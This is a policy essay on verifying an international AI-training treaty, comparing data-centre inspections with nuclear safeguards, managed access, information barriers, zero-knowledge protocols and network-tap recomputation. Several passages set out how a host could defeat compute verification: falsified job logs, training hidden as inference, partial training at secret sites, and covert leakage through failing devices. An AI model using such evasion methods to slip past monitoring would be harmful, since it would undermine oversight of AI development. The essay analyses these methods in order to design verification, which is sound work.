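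Legal status matters more than knowledge in deciding who may inspect weapon designs. South African engineers who had built bombs would have learned little from Libya's drawings, but Kelley's rule would have barred them from inspecting them. Pakistan, where the drawings came from, would not qualify either. The rule is therefore more unequal than the danger of spreading knowledge would justify. The inequality also reinforces itself, because a state without the knowledge has no way to earn the right to judge the designs. Governments have tolerated this partly because the Non-Proliferation Treaty had already divided them into two classes. Negotiators of a new AI treaty would first have to persuade governments to accept such a division.

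Borrowing experts also means depending on the governments that lend them. In 1991 the United States gave the inspectors weapons engineers and accurate, valuable intelligence. By 2002, Kelley writes, it gave them little intelligence, much of it ten years old, and only one other government offered significant help. Even a willing government can send the wrong people. When the Iraq team asked Germany for physicists that year, most of those who applied were young specialists in high-energy physics with no experience of engineering or weapons. A request for "machine-learning researchers" could easily go wrong in the same way, since most of them have never worked on a large training run. Relying on a few governments also creates worse problems, including their use of inspections to gather intelligence for themselves.

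Accounting for nuclear material is also harder to separate from knowledge of weapon design than the principle suggests. A Malaysian company made centrifuge parts for Libya out of ordinary metals, and safeguards did not detect it because no nuclear material was involved. In Libya's missile factories, Kelley found vacuum furnaces that could have melted uranium for a bomb. The IAEA soon dropped the factories from its routine inspections because they handled no nuclear material. An inspector who only counts uranium will miss such parts and furnaces, because recognizing them requires some knowledge of how to make a weapon.

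Even a plain account of a weapons program can be sensitive. The "shopping list" that the IAEA cut from Iraq's declaration covered equipment and suppliers, and South Africa was more anxious to protect its suppliers than its bomb design. Since its experience in Iraq, the IAEA has trained inspectors to look for undeclared activity as well as check accounting records, which brings ordinary inspectors closer to sensitive information.

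### Where the line would fall in AI

An AI inspectorate could apply the same principle by treating chips like uranium and training methods like bomb designs. Some tasks would then fit clearly into one category, but several would not.

| AI task | Nearest nuclear task | Who did the nuclear task | Which side of the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting chips and comparing chip-hours with declarations | Weighing uranium and checking the books | Inspectors from over 100 states | Accounting |
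| Recognising disguised training | Finding undeclared centrifuges | Experts from states that already enriched uranium | In between |
| Re-running samples of declared training | None, as inspectors may not operate a plant | Nobody | Depends on who runs it and what the inspector sees |
| Reviewing code and data | Reading bomb drawings | Two cleared inspectors | Design |

Accounting works less well for compute than for uranium. Inspectors can weigh uranium again a year later to check whether any has left the plant or gone missing, but they can't re-measure a chip-hour after somebody has used it. They could still draw a boundary around a secret part of a training run, as they can around a secret step in a fuel plant, and measure the compute that goes in. That would be enough to verify a limit on total FLOP, which would apply however the developer spent them. It would not help verify a rule about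 training methods, because nothing measurable comes out to show what happened inside the boundary.

Setting the limit is also harder for AI training than for uranium. Weapons experts do not have to keep revising the quantity of uranium that inspectors look for, but a FLOP limit would have to come down almost every year to keep pace with better training methods. Somebody who knows the latest methods would have to recommend each cut, and states without that knowledge would have to trust the recommendation. Design knowledge would therefore keep affecting the accounting, even if inspectors never read any code.

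The United States and China are the obvious candidates to supply cleared inspectors for the design side. Libya's drawings went to an American and a Frenchman, whose governments were allies. An American and a Chinese inspector who reached the same conclusion about a third country's training run would be more convincing, because each government would have a reason to expose the other's mistakes. But both countries would also benefit from keeping everyone else behind, so their agreement would be much weaker evidence on questions where their interests coincided, such as how strictly to treat a new entrant.

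A security clearance would be less reassuring in AI inspections than in nuclear ones. It shows that an inspector's own government trusts them with its secrets, which helped when the danger was that a bomb design might reach a country without nuclear weapons. But a Chinese company would worry that an American inspector was loyal to Washington, so Washington's vetting would not make it feel safer showing them its training code.

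The nuclear cases don't help with this, because all three countries had given up their weapons programmes or were being forced to, and none competed in nuclear technology with the states that sent the experts. The five nuclear-weapon states have never opened their own designs to IAEA inspectors. A plan for the agency to check material from American and Russian weapons ended in 2002 without going into operation. An AI treaty would have to start with the hardest case, because the developers with the most valuable secrets are also the ones whose training runs most need inspecting.

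## Can managed access protect training methods during an inspection?

Inspectors often have to enter sites whose owners have secrets to protect. The usual compromise is managed access, where inspectors work under agreed limits, such as covered equipment or restricted routes, that protect the secrets but still let them answer their question. Nuclear and chemical treaties provide for it, and uranium enrichment plants are the closest precedent for a data centre.

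### What the host may hide

Article 7 of the IAEA's Additional Protocol lets a state ask for managed access for three reasons: to stop the spread of information that would help others build weapons, to meet safety or security requirements, or to protect commercial secrets. The state may say in advance where it expects to need managed access. But the restrictions must not prevent inspectors from doing the work needed to provide "credible assurance of the absence of undeclared nuclear material and activities" at the site. If the state cannot let inspectors into certain places at all, it must make every reasonable effort to satisfy them in some other way, perhaps at a neighbouring site.

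Article 4, reprinted in the *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), gives the state time to prepare. The IAEA must normally give at least 24 hours' written notice, with its reasons, or two hours' if inspectors are already visiting the same site. If something in a state's declaration looks wrong, the state can explain it before the IAEA draws any conclusion. State officials may accompany the inspectors throughout.

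The rules for challenge inspections, in which one country demands a check on another, are more specific. Under the *Chemical Weapons Convention*, which the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) administers, a host may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers and switch off displays. It may also limit chemical analysis to checking for listed substances, and ask inspectors to choose a certain number of buildings at random instead of entering them all. In return, it must make every reasonable effort to show that anything it hides is unrelated to the suspected violation, for example by lifting part of a cover or letting inspectors look in from the doorway. No member requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years, so governments have tried these rules only in exercises.

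Logging off the computers makes sense at a chemical plant, where they hold secrets but the evidence is mostly in the tanks and pipes. In a data centre, the computers hold the evidence as well as the secrets, so logging them off would also keep inspectors from the evidence they need.

### Inside the centrifuge hall

An enrichment plant connects large numbers of centrifuges with pipes to form cascades. Commercial plants usually enrich uranium to 5 per cent or less for power stations, but the same machines could enrich it to the roughly 90 per cent that suits a bomb. Inspectors therefore want to see the cascades, but the host wants to keep them out because the centrifuge design is a commercial secret and would help another country build its own centrifuges.

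The Dutch enrichment plant at Almelo refused to let inspectors into its enrichment hall. From outside, they could not give any assurance that the plant was not diverting uranium or enriching it too far. In *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a set of recollections from the American government laboratory PNNL, a former IAEA official remembers the uproar that followed the refusal. Walker (2017) writes in *The Hexapartite Safeguards Project* that such disagreements delayed a standard approach for more than a decade.

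In November 1980, six countries with centrifuge technology (the United States, Britain, West Germany, the Netherlands, Japan and Australia) began a joint project with the IAEA and Euratom, the European Community's nuclear inspectorate. Even Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands, which shared the company that ran Almelo, struggled to agree. Walker's account, based on released government documents, describes British and German fears in late 1981 that the Dutch would make their own deal with the inspectors.

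In *Selection of Potential IAEA Inspection Strategies Involving Cascade Access*, an American paper written for the project, Gordon, Stewart and colleagues (1981) considered 290 combinations of instruments, locations and working arrangements for a plant in Ohio and reduced them to ten strategies. They found that the cascade floor would provide most of the information inspectors needed but would also expose the most technology. Dividing the floor up would not help, since any corridor would be about as useful and as revealing as any other.

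They therefore looked for ways to monitor the floor without going onto it, such as radiation detectors on the roof or instruments on the overhead crane. They rejected having an employee carry a video camera around on the inspectors' instructions, because the host would control the camera and could mislead the inspectors about where it was or what it was filming.

After two and a half years, the project decided to let inspectors into the halls, but only occasionally and without warning. *Safeguards Approach for Gas Centrifuge Type Enrichment Plants* (Menzel) calls this "limited-frequency unannounced access". According to *Safeguards at Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants*, a set of teaching slides from Los Alamos (Boyer, 2014), the host must admit inspectors within two hours of a request, and a plant with a capacity below 1,000 tonnes of separative work a year (a measure of how much enriching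 it does) receives 4 to 12 such visits annually. Inspectors also make regular visits outside the halls.

Once inside, inspectors can look around, measure radiation, take samples and check seals. The IAEA's guide for plant designers, *International Safeguards in the Design of Enrichment Plants*, lists what inspectors look for: equipment for adding or removing undeclared uranium, undocumented pipes leaving the cascade area, and changes to the declared pipework. It suggests fixed routes from which inspectors can see the pipes but not the secret technology. The host may use covers only where keeping inspectors away from a location would not protect the secret well enough. The IAEA and the state can both seal sensitive drawings kept on site.

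This compromise is possible because the secret design is mostly inside the centrifuges, while signs of misuse tend to appear in the pipes, valves and cylinders around them. Uranium also leaves traces, which the IAEA has sampled in cascade halls since 1996 and which can reveal enrichment above the declared level even after it has stopped.

It is harder to say how well the visits work. Neither Boyer nor the IAEA guide reports a visit that caught a plant cheating, or one that missed cheating that later came to light. The known weaknesses, including timing, come from analysis. Boyer, Erpenbeck and colleagues (2010) concluded in *Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants Inspection Frequency and Remote Monitoring Issues* that unannounced visits can catch production of bomb-grade uranium only if making enough for one weapon takes about 20 to 30 days, which is likely only in small plants.

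Suppose a plant receives 12 visits a year on random days, and a visit always exposes any misuse under way. If the misuse lasts 25 days, the chance of detecting it is 1 − (1 − 25/365)^12, or about 57 per cent. If it lasts five days, the chance is only 15 per cent. By Boyer's rule of thumb, a plant with a capacity of 1,000 tonnes could do the separative work for one bomb in about two days, although rearranging the cascades would take extra time. Boyer and colleagues therefore favour instruments that run continuously at large plants.

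A host can also hide too much. When IAEA inspectors arrived at Brazil's Resende plant in 2004, they found large parts of it behind walls and coverings (Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman, 2014, *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?*). Brazil said it was protecting commercial secrets, and it agreed to a visit later that year. Kuperman and colleagues treat Brazil as a responsible country with ordinary commercial worries, but a country that was cheating could have hidden its equipment in the same way and also cited commercial secrecy.

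### An imagined visit to a data centre

In a hypothetical inspection, the site has 16,000 chips in 500 racks, and each chip can perform 10^15 FLOP per second. The host declares that 4,000 chips trained a model over the past 90 days at 40 per cent utilisation, for a total of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, while the other 12,000 only ran existing models for users.

The treaty limits a training run to 3 × 10^25 FLOP. To exceed that, the host would have had to add about 5,650 of the 12,000 chips to the run for the whole period, or all of them for 42 days. In either case, about 47 per cent of the chip time declared as inference would have been used for training.

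| Step | What the host shows | What it hides | What an expert could still infer | What the hiding costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration | Number of chips, total FLOP, the use of each hall | Size of the model and its data set | Roughly how large the model is | Inspectors cannot check the total against the model |
| Chip count | Racks, serial numbers, a few opened servers | Screens and project names | Cluster layout, cooling, suppliers | Very little |
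| Cabling | Which racks connect, and how fast | Settings of the network switches | How the developer may divide a model among chips | Little, if the cables stay in place |
| Power records | Hourly use in each hall | Second-by-second readings | How busy the chips are, and when work stops | The rhythm that distinguishes training |
| Shrouded racks | Power supply and cooling pipes | The equipment inside | Roughly how powerful it is | Depends on how many racks are covered |
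| Job logs | Size, time and type of sampled jobs | Code, settings and data | Pace of experiments, frequency of failures, utilisation | Proof that the log is true |
| Interviews | Answers to agreed questions | Details of methods | Who the key engineers are | The chance to follow up a strange answer |

Inspectors first compare serial numbers with the manufacturer's sales records. They also open a few servers of their own choosing to check that the labels match the chips. An expert who walks past the racks will notice how the host arranges and cools them, which a competitor might find mildly useful.

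Cables are the nearest equivalent to the pipes in a centrifuge hall. Chips must exchange huge amounts of data during training, whereas a model answering users mostly sends out text. Scher and Thiergart therefore suggest dividing chips into groups of, for example, 128, with fast connections inside each group and only a slow one to the outside. The 12,000 chips would form about 94 groups, and an inspector could check the connections without seeing any code. The host could not use software to make a slow cable faster, and would probably struggle to rewire 94 groups on two hours' notice.

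But slow connections would not stop every kind of training. In reinforcement learning, the separate groups could write practice answers and send the text to the 4,000 training chips, which would learn from it. Scher and Thiergart also expect developers to get better at spreading training over distant machines, so the permitted connection speed might have to fall.

Power records present a harder choice, because readings detailed enough to reveal training also reveal something about the method. Hourly totals confirm that the chips were busy, which nobody disputes, but they average out the rapid rise and fall in power that indicates training. Suppose more detailed readings show that each training step takes two seconds, in which time the 4,000 chips perform 3.2 × 10^18 FLOP. An expert who guesses that the model has 100 billion parameters can divide that total by six times the number of parameters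 to get about 5.3 million tokens per step. This is the batch size, which the developer may have run many experiments to choose.

The inspectors then come to 20 covered racks, which the host says contain prototype chips. Twenty ordinary racks hold 640 chips, which could have added only about 2 × 10^24 FLOP to the training run. That would not have pushed it over the limit unless the hidden chips were about nine times as fast as the others. After checking the power and cooling these racks receive, the inspectors could reasonably leave the covers on, though they could not if the host had covered 180 racks. A treaty could therefore cap the total capacity a host may hide, so that the two sides don't have to argue about every cover.

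Next, the inspectors choose ten combinations of an inference rack and a day at random, and watch as an employee looks up the jobs that ran on each. If 47 per cent of the declared inference time had really been training, and the log were accurate, the chance that all ten checks would show no training would be less than 0.2 per cent. If the host had concealed that its chips reached 50 per cent utilisation, it would have needed to use only 31 per cent of the inference time for training to break the limit, and the chance would rise to 2.5 per cent. Even then, ten entries would be good evidence, and the host would reveal very little by showing them.

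But the host could falsify the log. It controls the software that writes the log, and a host willing to break the treaty would also be willing to label a training job as inference. Gordon and colleagues rejected the employee's video camera for the same reason.

To find out what a job did, the inspectors would have to read its code or re-run part of it. The host could cover the lines that contain its methods, but the remaining code might only load data and run a model, which inference software also does. If the host uncovers those lines, the inspectors can see how the developer trains. Managed access therefore protects secrets well when inspectors are looking at hardware, but it is less useful for software, which contains the evidence needed to settle a claim about training.

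Surprise inspections are also less useful for AI training than for centrifuge halls. A host can stop a training job in minutes, and it would have two hours before it had to let inspectors in. The job leaves no trace on the chips comparable to the uranium particles that inspectors can find in a centrifuge hall months later. Inspectors therefore need reliable records from before they arrived, which managed access cannot create.

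Interviews can partly make up for this. Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblower programmes to work well for a wide range of claims, and note that earlier agreements have used them. An engineer can say whether any job used more than 4,000 chips without explaining how the job worked, and a lie becomes harder to sustain as more people have to repeat it. But engineers may be less frank with a government official in the room, and the interviewer needs to know enough about training to recognise an evasive answer.

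### Would a checklist be enough?

If the two sides agreed on a checklist and fixed questions in advance, ordinary inspectors would need to know much less. They could check whether any cable left a group of 128 chips, or whether a sampled job had used more chips than the host declared, and compare the answer with what the treaty permits. An inspector using the IAEA's list for centrifuge halls can likewise compare pipes with a drawing without knowing how to design a centrifuge. The host would also benefit from knowing what inspectors could ask, because it could prepare answers that revealed as little as possible.

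For declared activity, this is a good answer to Premise 2 of the dilemma, that judging the findings takes expertise in training. A checklist is much weaker against cheating it doesn't cover. Boyer and colleagues describe three ways to misuse an enrichment plant. The operator could enrich uranium too far, divert some of the declared uranium, or secretly bring in extra uranium, enrich it to the normal level and send it to a hidden plant to be enriched further. The project's approach from the early 1980s dealt explicitly with the first two but not the third.

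By 2010, the IAEA had moved to close this gap with random inspections and a "mailbox", to which operators regularly submit their figures so inspectors can check them on surprise visits. The gap may have been a compromise rather than an oversight, because West Germany and Japan had disagreed with the United States about whether safeguards should cover undeclared activity. An inspector who faithfully followed the original approach could have missed this kind of cheating for more than 20 years.

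The equivalent in AI would be training that happens partly elsewhere. A developer could begin a run at a secret site, bring in the half-trained model and declare only the rest of the training. The declared FLOP total, the cables and the job logs could all be correct, yet the full run would exceed the limit. A checklist could include a question about where each model came from, but someone who understands training would first have to think of this trick. Such experts would also have to revise the list as training methods change.

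A mailbox would also help in AI. If the data centre had to submit its job records every hour, before it knew which ones inspectors would choose, it could not rewrite them when a visit was announced, though it could still mislabel a job from the start.

No checklist for a declared site can show that a country has no secret ones. Kuperman and colleagues recount that in August 2012 the IAEA could still verify the nuclear material Iran had declared, but reported that it was "unable to provide credible assurance" about undeclared material and activities. Iran was not applying the Additional Protocol, so the agency lacked the wider access it needed to check for them. In AI, the search for hidden sites would rely more on chip sales records and national intelligence than on visits to known data centres.

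A host that plans to cheat can also prepare for fixed questions. A treaty could let a few experts from countries that already train frontier models ask questions that are not on the list, while the other inspectors keep to it. That would make cheating harder to plan, but an honest host would have less time to work out what its answers might reveal.

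## Can black-box tools check a training run without revealing it?

Under managed access, the host must either show inspectors its code or leave them unsure what a computer job really did. A black-box tool would avoid that choice by processing the secret data and releasing only an agreed result, such as yes or no. Nuclear scientists have worked on such tools since the 1990s, and designs for AI now face some of the same problems.

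### Plutonium behind an information barrier

Between 1996 and 2002, the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on the Trilateral Initiative, a plan for the agency to monitor plutonium and uranium that the two countries no longer needed for weapons. Some of it was still in the form of warhead parts, and converting it all into less revealing forms could have taken decades. The three parties considered every possible measurement method and concluded that each could reveal weapon secrets if inspectors saw the raw data, according to *Report on the Trilateral Initiative* (2001) by Thomas Shea, who ran the agency's office for the project.

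They agreed on three questions about each sealed container: whether it held plutonium, whether the plutonium was weapons-grade, and whether there was more than a minimum amount. *Attribute Verification Systems with Information Barriers for Classified Forms of Plutonium* (Langner, Hsue and colleagues, 2001) describes a device called the AVNG that would check all three. It used gamma rays to identify plutonium and to check that there was less than a tenth as much plutonium-240 as plutonium-239. It combined the gamma-ray data with a count of neutrons from the container to work out the plutonium's mass.

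These readings were secret, so the device needed an information barrier, meaning hardware and procedures that keep a tool's secret measurements from the inspector. A computer inside a shielded cabinet compared each reading with its threshold and sent only the outcome through a one-way link, where it lit a green lamp for yes or a red one for no. The computer had no hard drive, and its memory lost the readings when the power went off. If anyone opened the cabinet, a separate security circuit cut the power.

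Because of the barrier, inspectors could not tell from outside whether the cabinet was working properly or would light the green lamp for anything. The designers included an open mode, in which inspectors could test the device on unclassified plutonium and see all the readings. The security circuit sent no signals to the measuring equipment, which made it harder to rig the equipment to behave differently in secure mode. But the unclassified samples might be quite unlike real warhead parts. Two American prototypes also developed intermittent faults that appeared only in secure mode, when nobody could see the diagnostic information, and the engineers lost a lot of time looking for the causes.

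The IAEA never used the AVNG in an inspection. In 2002 the American and Russian governments declared the study complete, and neither signed an agreement to put it into practice. Shea's 2008 article *The Trilateral Initiative* blames the arrival of the Bush and Putin administrations, which were less interested than their predecessors. It also quotes the project's final report, which found no technical problem that would stop the IAEA from doing the work.

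Mayhew (2021), in *Verification Is Possible*, agrees that political will ran out first, but lists authentication among the unresolved difficulties. Authentication means making sure that a device works as designed and its results are genuine. If the IAEA supplied the device, the host would examine it by secret methods, and might reject it without explanation or never give it back. If the host built it, the IAEA would have to rule out tampering without seeing the secret readings. In 2001, Shea himself had called authentication the agency's most challenging task. American and Russian scientists kept working together and by 2010 had demonstrated a prototype that satisfied Russian security officials, but the IAEA would still have had to authenticate it.

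### Comparing warheads without measuring them

A different approach avoids recording the secret. Glaser, Barak and Goldston, in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, borrowed it from cryptography, where a zero-knowledge protocol convinces someone that a statement is true while revealing nothing else. In their example, Alice has two bags of marbles and wants to prove to Bob that both contain the same number, without telling him the number. She prepares ten pairs of buckets and puts the same random number of marbles in both buckets of each pair. Bob chooses nine pairs and checks them. Alice then empties one bag into each bucket of the last pair, and Bob counts the marbles in each bucket. If the totals match, the bags almost certainly matched too, but Bob can't tell how many marbles came from the bags.

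The version in *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014) uses neutrons instead of marbles. Suppose a detector would record 1,200 neutrons with nothing in the way, and 700 with a genuine warhead in front of it. The inspection then has four steps:

1. The two sides agree that one warhead is genuine and will serve as the reference.
2. The host privately exposes each detector to the number of neutrons the warhead would block, which is 500 in this case.
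3. The inspector randomly decides which set of detectors goes behind the reference and which goes behind the item under test.
4. A neutron beam passes through both. A genuine item adds 700 to the 500 already recorded, so the detector shows 1,200.

Every detector behind a genuine warhead should show 1,200, apart from random noise, whatever the warhead looks like inside. The inspector could have predicted that number and so learns nothing about the design. A host with a fake could prepare a set of detectors to match it, but would not know where the inspector would put them. With one reference and one fake, the host would escape detection half the time, and the chance of escaping it for five rounds would be 1 in 32. A mismatch would also penalize the host by revealing part of what it recorded in advance.

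Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, tried this with steel and aluminium cubes under a hood and a row of seven detectors. When the arrangement of cubes matched the reference, the readings differed from the expected total by no more than chance would explain. Three of the four altered arrangements were unmistakable. The fourth, with one steel cube replaced by aluminium, was only weakly detectable (P = 0.013), so a rule strict enough to catch it would also reject about 1 in 77 genuine objects unless the inspectors measured for longer. The experiment used one angle, one neutron energy and no nuclear material.

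Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues at Sandia, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, reviewed the protocol in *Zero Knowledge Protocol* and found a more basic limitation. The protocol only proves that the objects are alike, so a host could pass with any number of identical empty containers. Inspectors therefore need a reference warhead they already trust, perhaps one they choose from a deployed missile, and must keep track of it between inspections. Marleau and colleagues also warn that a slight misalignment between warhead and detectors, too small to notice in one measurement, could reveal secrets over many.

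### Network taps and a sealed room

Declared training is easier to check in one respect, because anyone with the code, data and saved weights can rerun the same steps to produce a reference. Two firms are building tools on this basis, and most of what is known about their progress comes from the firms themselves. Amodo's pilot combines taps on network cables with recomputation, which means rerunning declared work. Its announcement includes no results.

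Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes an 18-month project on two servers with eight H100 chips each. It will test claims about where the chips are, how the operator uses them and which model they have loaded. The institute that hosts the servers will plan attacks without showing Lucid the plan. This should provide independent evidence, but there are no results yet. Lucid calls the system "not a treaty-grade verification stack" and says nobody has worked out how to extend it from two servers to 100,000 chips.

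One of Lucid's targets is to estimate computation from power use to within 10 per cent on standard benchmarks. Meeting it would be weak evidence that the method can detect cheating, since Kimpson, Baker and Graham found that even a perfect power meter can miss a large amount of hidden work. The attacks on the power readings will test this better.

Lucid also summarises a progress report by Amodo, which found that the algorithms for recomputation had advanced well but almost everything needed to deploy them had not. Work on securing the recomputation servers and installing taps safely was not on track, and nobody had begun adversarial tests of recomputation. Amodo has little reason to exaggerate these gaps in its own field, although the gaps help Lucid justify its project.

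*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a MIRI working draft in which Cankaya invites readers to find mistakes, describes more fully how the parts could fit together. The taps compute a hash of the traffic, which is a short string of digits that anyone with the same data can reproduce but nobody can turn back into the data. Only the hashes leave the building. Later, the inspectors choose some hashes at random, and the host must bring the matching data to a sealed room in its own data centre. Three sets of machines, belonging to the host, the inspectors and a third party, then re-run the job. If the results agree, only a verdict leaves the room.

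This design and its main alternatives compare as follows.

| Design | What goes in | What comes out | Who has access to the secrets | Overhead | Most advanced demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taps and recomputation | Network traffic, plus code, data and weights for the samples | Hashes, then a verdict | The host, and machines in the sealed room | Target of under 10 per cent of the cost of the monitored hardware | Amodo's pilot on one rack |
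| Proof about training data | Hashes of the data and saved weights, plus samples | Whether the declared data produced the model | As above | Storage, plus the re-run samples | Proposed tests, with no agreed set |
| Cryptographic zero-knowledge proof | The computation, on the host's machines | A proof that it was correct | Only the host | The main obstacle | A 2025 software prototype for tracking warheads |
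| Secure hardware | Code and model, inside a protected chip | A signed statement | The host, and anyone who can break into the chip | One of the things Lucid's tests should establish | Lucid's 16 chips, with no results yet |

Both the host and the inspectors must be able to trust the tap, though each suspects the other of tampering with it. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose splitting the light that carries the hashes, so that the host receives an exact copy of everything the inspectors get and can recompute it. The splitter can be two fused glass fibres, which have nowhere to hide a program. The device also rewrites parts of each message where the host could smuggle out information, such as padding and timing. It replaces some of these with random numbers that the host and inspectors generate jointly, so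 neither can use them as a code. Cankaya and colleagues have not built the device, but they think a small team could produce a demonstration version in a few months.

Their taps sit between the data centre and the outside world, so they cannot directly detect forbidden training inside. They are meant to stop its results from leaving through the cables. Guards and sensors would have to deal with smuggled disks and hidden radios. Monitoring training directly is harder, because the chips exchange far more data among themselves than they send outside. Cankaya says inspectors would have to seal off the whole training cluster as one unit or tap its much faster internal connections.

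Another check looks for a hidden model in the machines' memory. The inspectors fill all of the memory with random numbers, then ask for a few of them back too quickly for the machines to fetch them from elsewhere. If the memory is full of these numbers, it has no room for a secret model. Cankaya estimates that the check would take tens of minutes for the fast memory of a group of machines and hours for their disks. Amodo has begun experiments.

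### What recomputation would cost

Cankaya's 10 per cent limit is a target, not a measurement, and meeting it depends on how the parties choose samples. In the earlier example, inspectors repeated 60 of 1,000 segments, or 6 per cent of the work. If three sets of machines each did this, the total would be 18 per cent. To keep up with a run on 16,000 chips, the sealed room would then need 2,880 chips.

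Shorter segments would reduce the extra work. If the developer divided the same run into 10,000 segments, checking 60 at random would still give a 95 per cent chance of catching a host that had falsified 5 per cent of them, but the three sets of machines together would do only 1.8 per cent extra work. But the host would have to save the weights ten times as often. At two bytes per weight, each copy of a 400-billion-parameter model takes up 0.8 terabytes, so 10,000 copies would need 8,000 terabytes, plus space for the other data required to restart training.

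The re-run results must also match. Different chips can add the same numbers in a different order and get slightly different answers. Cankaya cites a system called Verde that gets identical results from a language model on several types of Nvidia chip by fixing the order and using more precise arithmetic. The design needs chips from different manufacturers, because a flaw shared by all three sets of machines could defeat the comparison, and getting identical results across manufacturers would be harder.

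When results differ, the cause could be cheating, a software bug or a cosmic ray. Cankaya expects inspectors to screen millions of jobs a day, so even a false-alarm rate of one in a million would produce several alarms daily. Engineers on the AVNG had similar trouble diagnosing faults, because the barrier that hid the secrets also hid the causes. The parties could investigate every alarm by opening the box, but that would reveal the secrets. If they instead dismiss alarms as technical problems, a cheat can use the same excuse.

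A proof about training data would use many of the same methods. The developer submits hashes of the data and the weights at regular intervals during training, and cannot swap either afterwards without changing the hashes. Re-running random segments then tests whether the data produced the weights, although the developer could still fabricate the record, as with any recomputation. The hashes also cannot show whether the data were permitted. To check that, software in the sealed room would have to read the data, and somebody would have to decide what it should look for.

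### Proofs and protected chips

Cryptographic zero-knowledge proofs would remove the need for a sealed room, since the host would do the computing and hand over only the proof. Marleau and colleagues give the example of someone who claims to know the secret factors of a large number. The checker sets puzzles that are easy with the factors and very hard without them, and a bluffer has a 50 per cent chance of failing each one. The same principle can be used to prove that any computation was correct, but this takes a lot of computing.

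If a proof takes 1,000 times as much computing as the work it covers, a developer willing to add 10 per cent to the training run's computing could cover only one of the 10,000 segments, but the inspectors need 60. Cankaya therefore keeps these proofs as a second choice until they mature. They already suit smaller tasks. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) presents working software that uses them to track declared warheads without disclosing sensitive details, though it does not measure the warheads. Even a proof that took little computing would only show that declared work was correct, and inspectors would still need another way to find undeclared work.

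With secure hardware, the chip does the checking. A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a chip whose contents even the chip's owner should be unable to read. It can sign a statement about the code and model it holds. Nvidia already sells AI chips with this feature, but Scher and Thiergart doubted in 2024 that existing chips would withstand attacks by a well-resourced state. They had more hope for a separate secure processor beside each AI chip, in a casing that destroys the chip if anyone tampers with it. They thought engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years. Two years later, Lucid still plans to use the protection built into existing chips to check which model is loaded.

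The deeper problem is that a rival may have altered the chip before it arrived. Researchers have made a chip malicious by changing only the chemical treatment of its transistors. Cankaya and colleagues say this change is nearly impossible to detect, even with an electron microscope. They cite a 2026 survey, which found that no single technique can rule out such tampering by a highly capable adversary, so their own design avoids any chip that both sides must trust.

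### What yes-or-no answers give away

A single yes-or-no answer reveals very little, but an inspector who can choose a series of questions can learn a lot. Suppose the amount of training data is secret, and the inspector knows only that it is between zero and 102.4 trillion tokens. The inspector asks whether it is above the midpoint, 51.2 trillion, and either answer rules out half the range. If the true figure is 37.23 trillion, the answer is no, and the next threshold is 25.6 trillion. After four questions, the figure must be between 32 and 38.4 trillion. After ten, the range has shrunk by a factor of 2^10, or 1,024, and the figure must be between 37.2 and 37.3 trillion.

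The parties must therefore fix the questions in advance. They also have to limit how often a test is repeated, because measurements contain random error, and the pass rate over many repeats can reveal how far the true value is from the threshold. If a device with normally distributed error passes the same item 84 times out of 100, the true value is about one standard deviation above the threshold. A treaty that lowered its FLOP limit every year could leak similar information if inspectors applied each new limit to old training runs.

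Fixed questions also help a cheating host, as they do on a site visit. Glaser and colleagues note that once the parties set a threshold for plutonium, the host knows exactly which thefts will go undetected. If each container must hold at least 3 kilograms but holds 4, the host can remove almost a kilogram from each without changing the answer.

Cankaya would preserve some surprise by letting inspectors re-examine old records with new software. But each new program can extract different information, so the design requires both the host and the inspectors to sign the code before the machines run it. A host with something to hide could refuse to sign a program that would expose it, citing the same worry about leaks as an honest host.

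A dishonest inspector can also get information out by making the device fail. If the inspectors' machine in the sealed room is programmed to disagree with the others whenever a certain fact is true, the missing verdict reveals that fact. Cankaya proposes an agreed limit on such failures. The limit would have to be low, because the machines have access to weights and training data, and even a few leaked bits could matter.

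The main data centre can tolerate more leakage of the host's results. At 1,000 bytes per second, smuggling out a 400-billion-parameter model would take about 25 years.

### Who checks the tool?

Premise 2, that judging the findings takes expertise in AI training, still applies to black-box tools. Reading a verdict doesn't require that expertise, but designing the software and investigating mismatches do, as with detectors of disguised training. Cankaya also argues that measuring only total FLOP, or the split between training and inference, would not be enough to stop covert development. If that is right, the software will have to recognise particular methods.

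Other people would have to authenticate the device, and they would need to know about chip design, cryptography, optical equipment and how a machine can accidentally leak information. This eases the dilemma, because someone who has spent years on network taps is hardly any closer to being able to train a frontier model. The basic skills are also common. Cankaya mentions that the German stock exchange operator uses 60 devices to tap and record traffic, and that about 100 American telecoms providers have interception equipment from a single supplier. Far more countries can train network engineers than can train frontier models. But far fewer engineers can find a flaw that another state's best engineers have hidden.

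The new skill is also dual-use. An expert who can find a backdoor in a monitoring device knows a good deal about how to add one, and taps are already used for surveillance. Lucid's testers will practise faking a chip's identity and sending data out by hidden routes, which would also be useful to a spy. These skills could therefore make it easier to steal a developer's weights and code.

Teaching these skills probably gives states only modest uplift, since universities and security firms already teach them and many governments employ hackers. Detailed knowledge of the devices inside a rival's data centres would help a state much more, and the state could get it through the inspectors it sent to authenticate those devices. A treaty could reduce this risk by publishing the designs and letting outsiders look for flaws before installation, as Lucid intends to do on a small scale. States could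 then share the test results without sending experts to every site, though they would still need to know that the installed devices matched the published design.

Whether a state without the skill can judge the findings depends largely on who makes the machines. Under Cankaya's design, a country can trust only chips it made and assembled itself. The United States and China could supply their own machines for the sealed room, but most states cannot make the chips and would have to rely on the third party's machines. Several states could pay for a set together, but they would have to trust whichever of them made it. By this standard, fewer states could fully judge the findings than could learn to read a training log.

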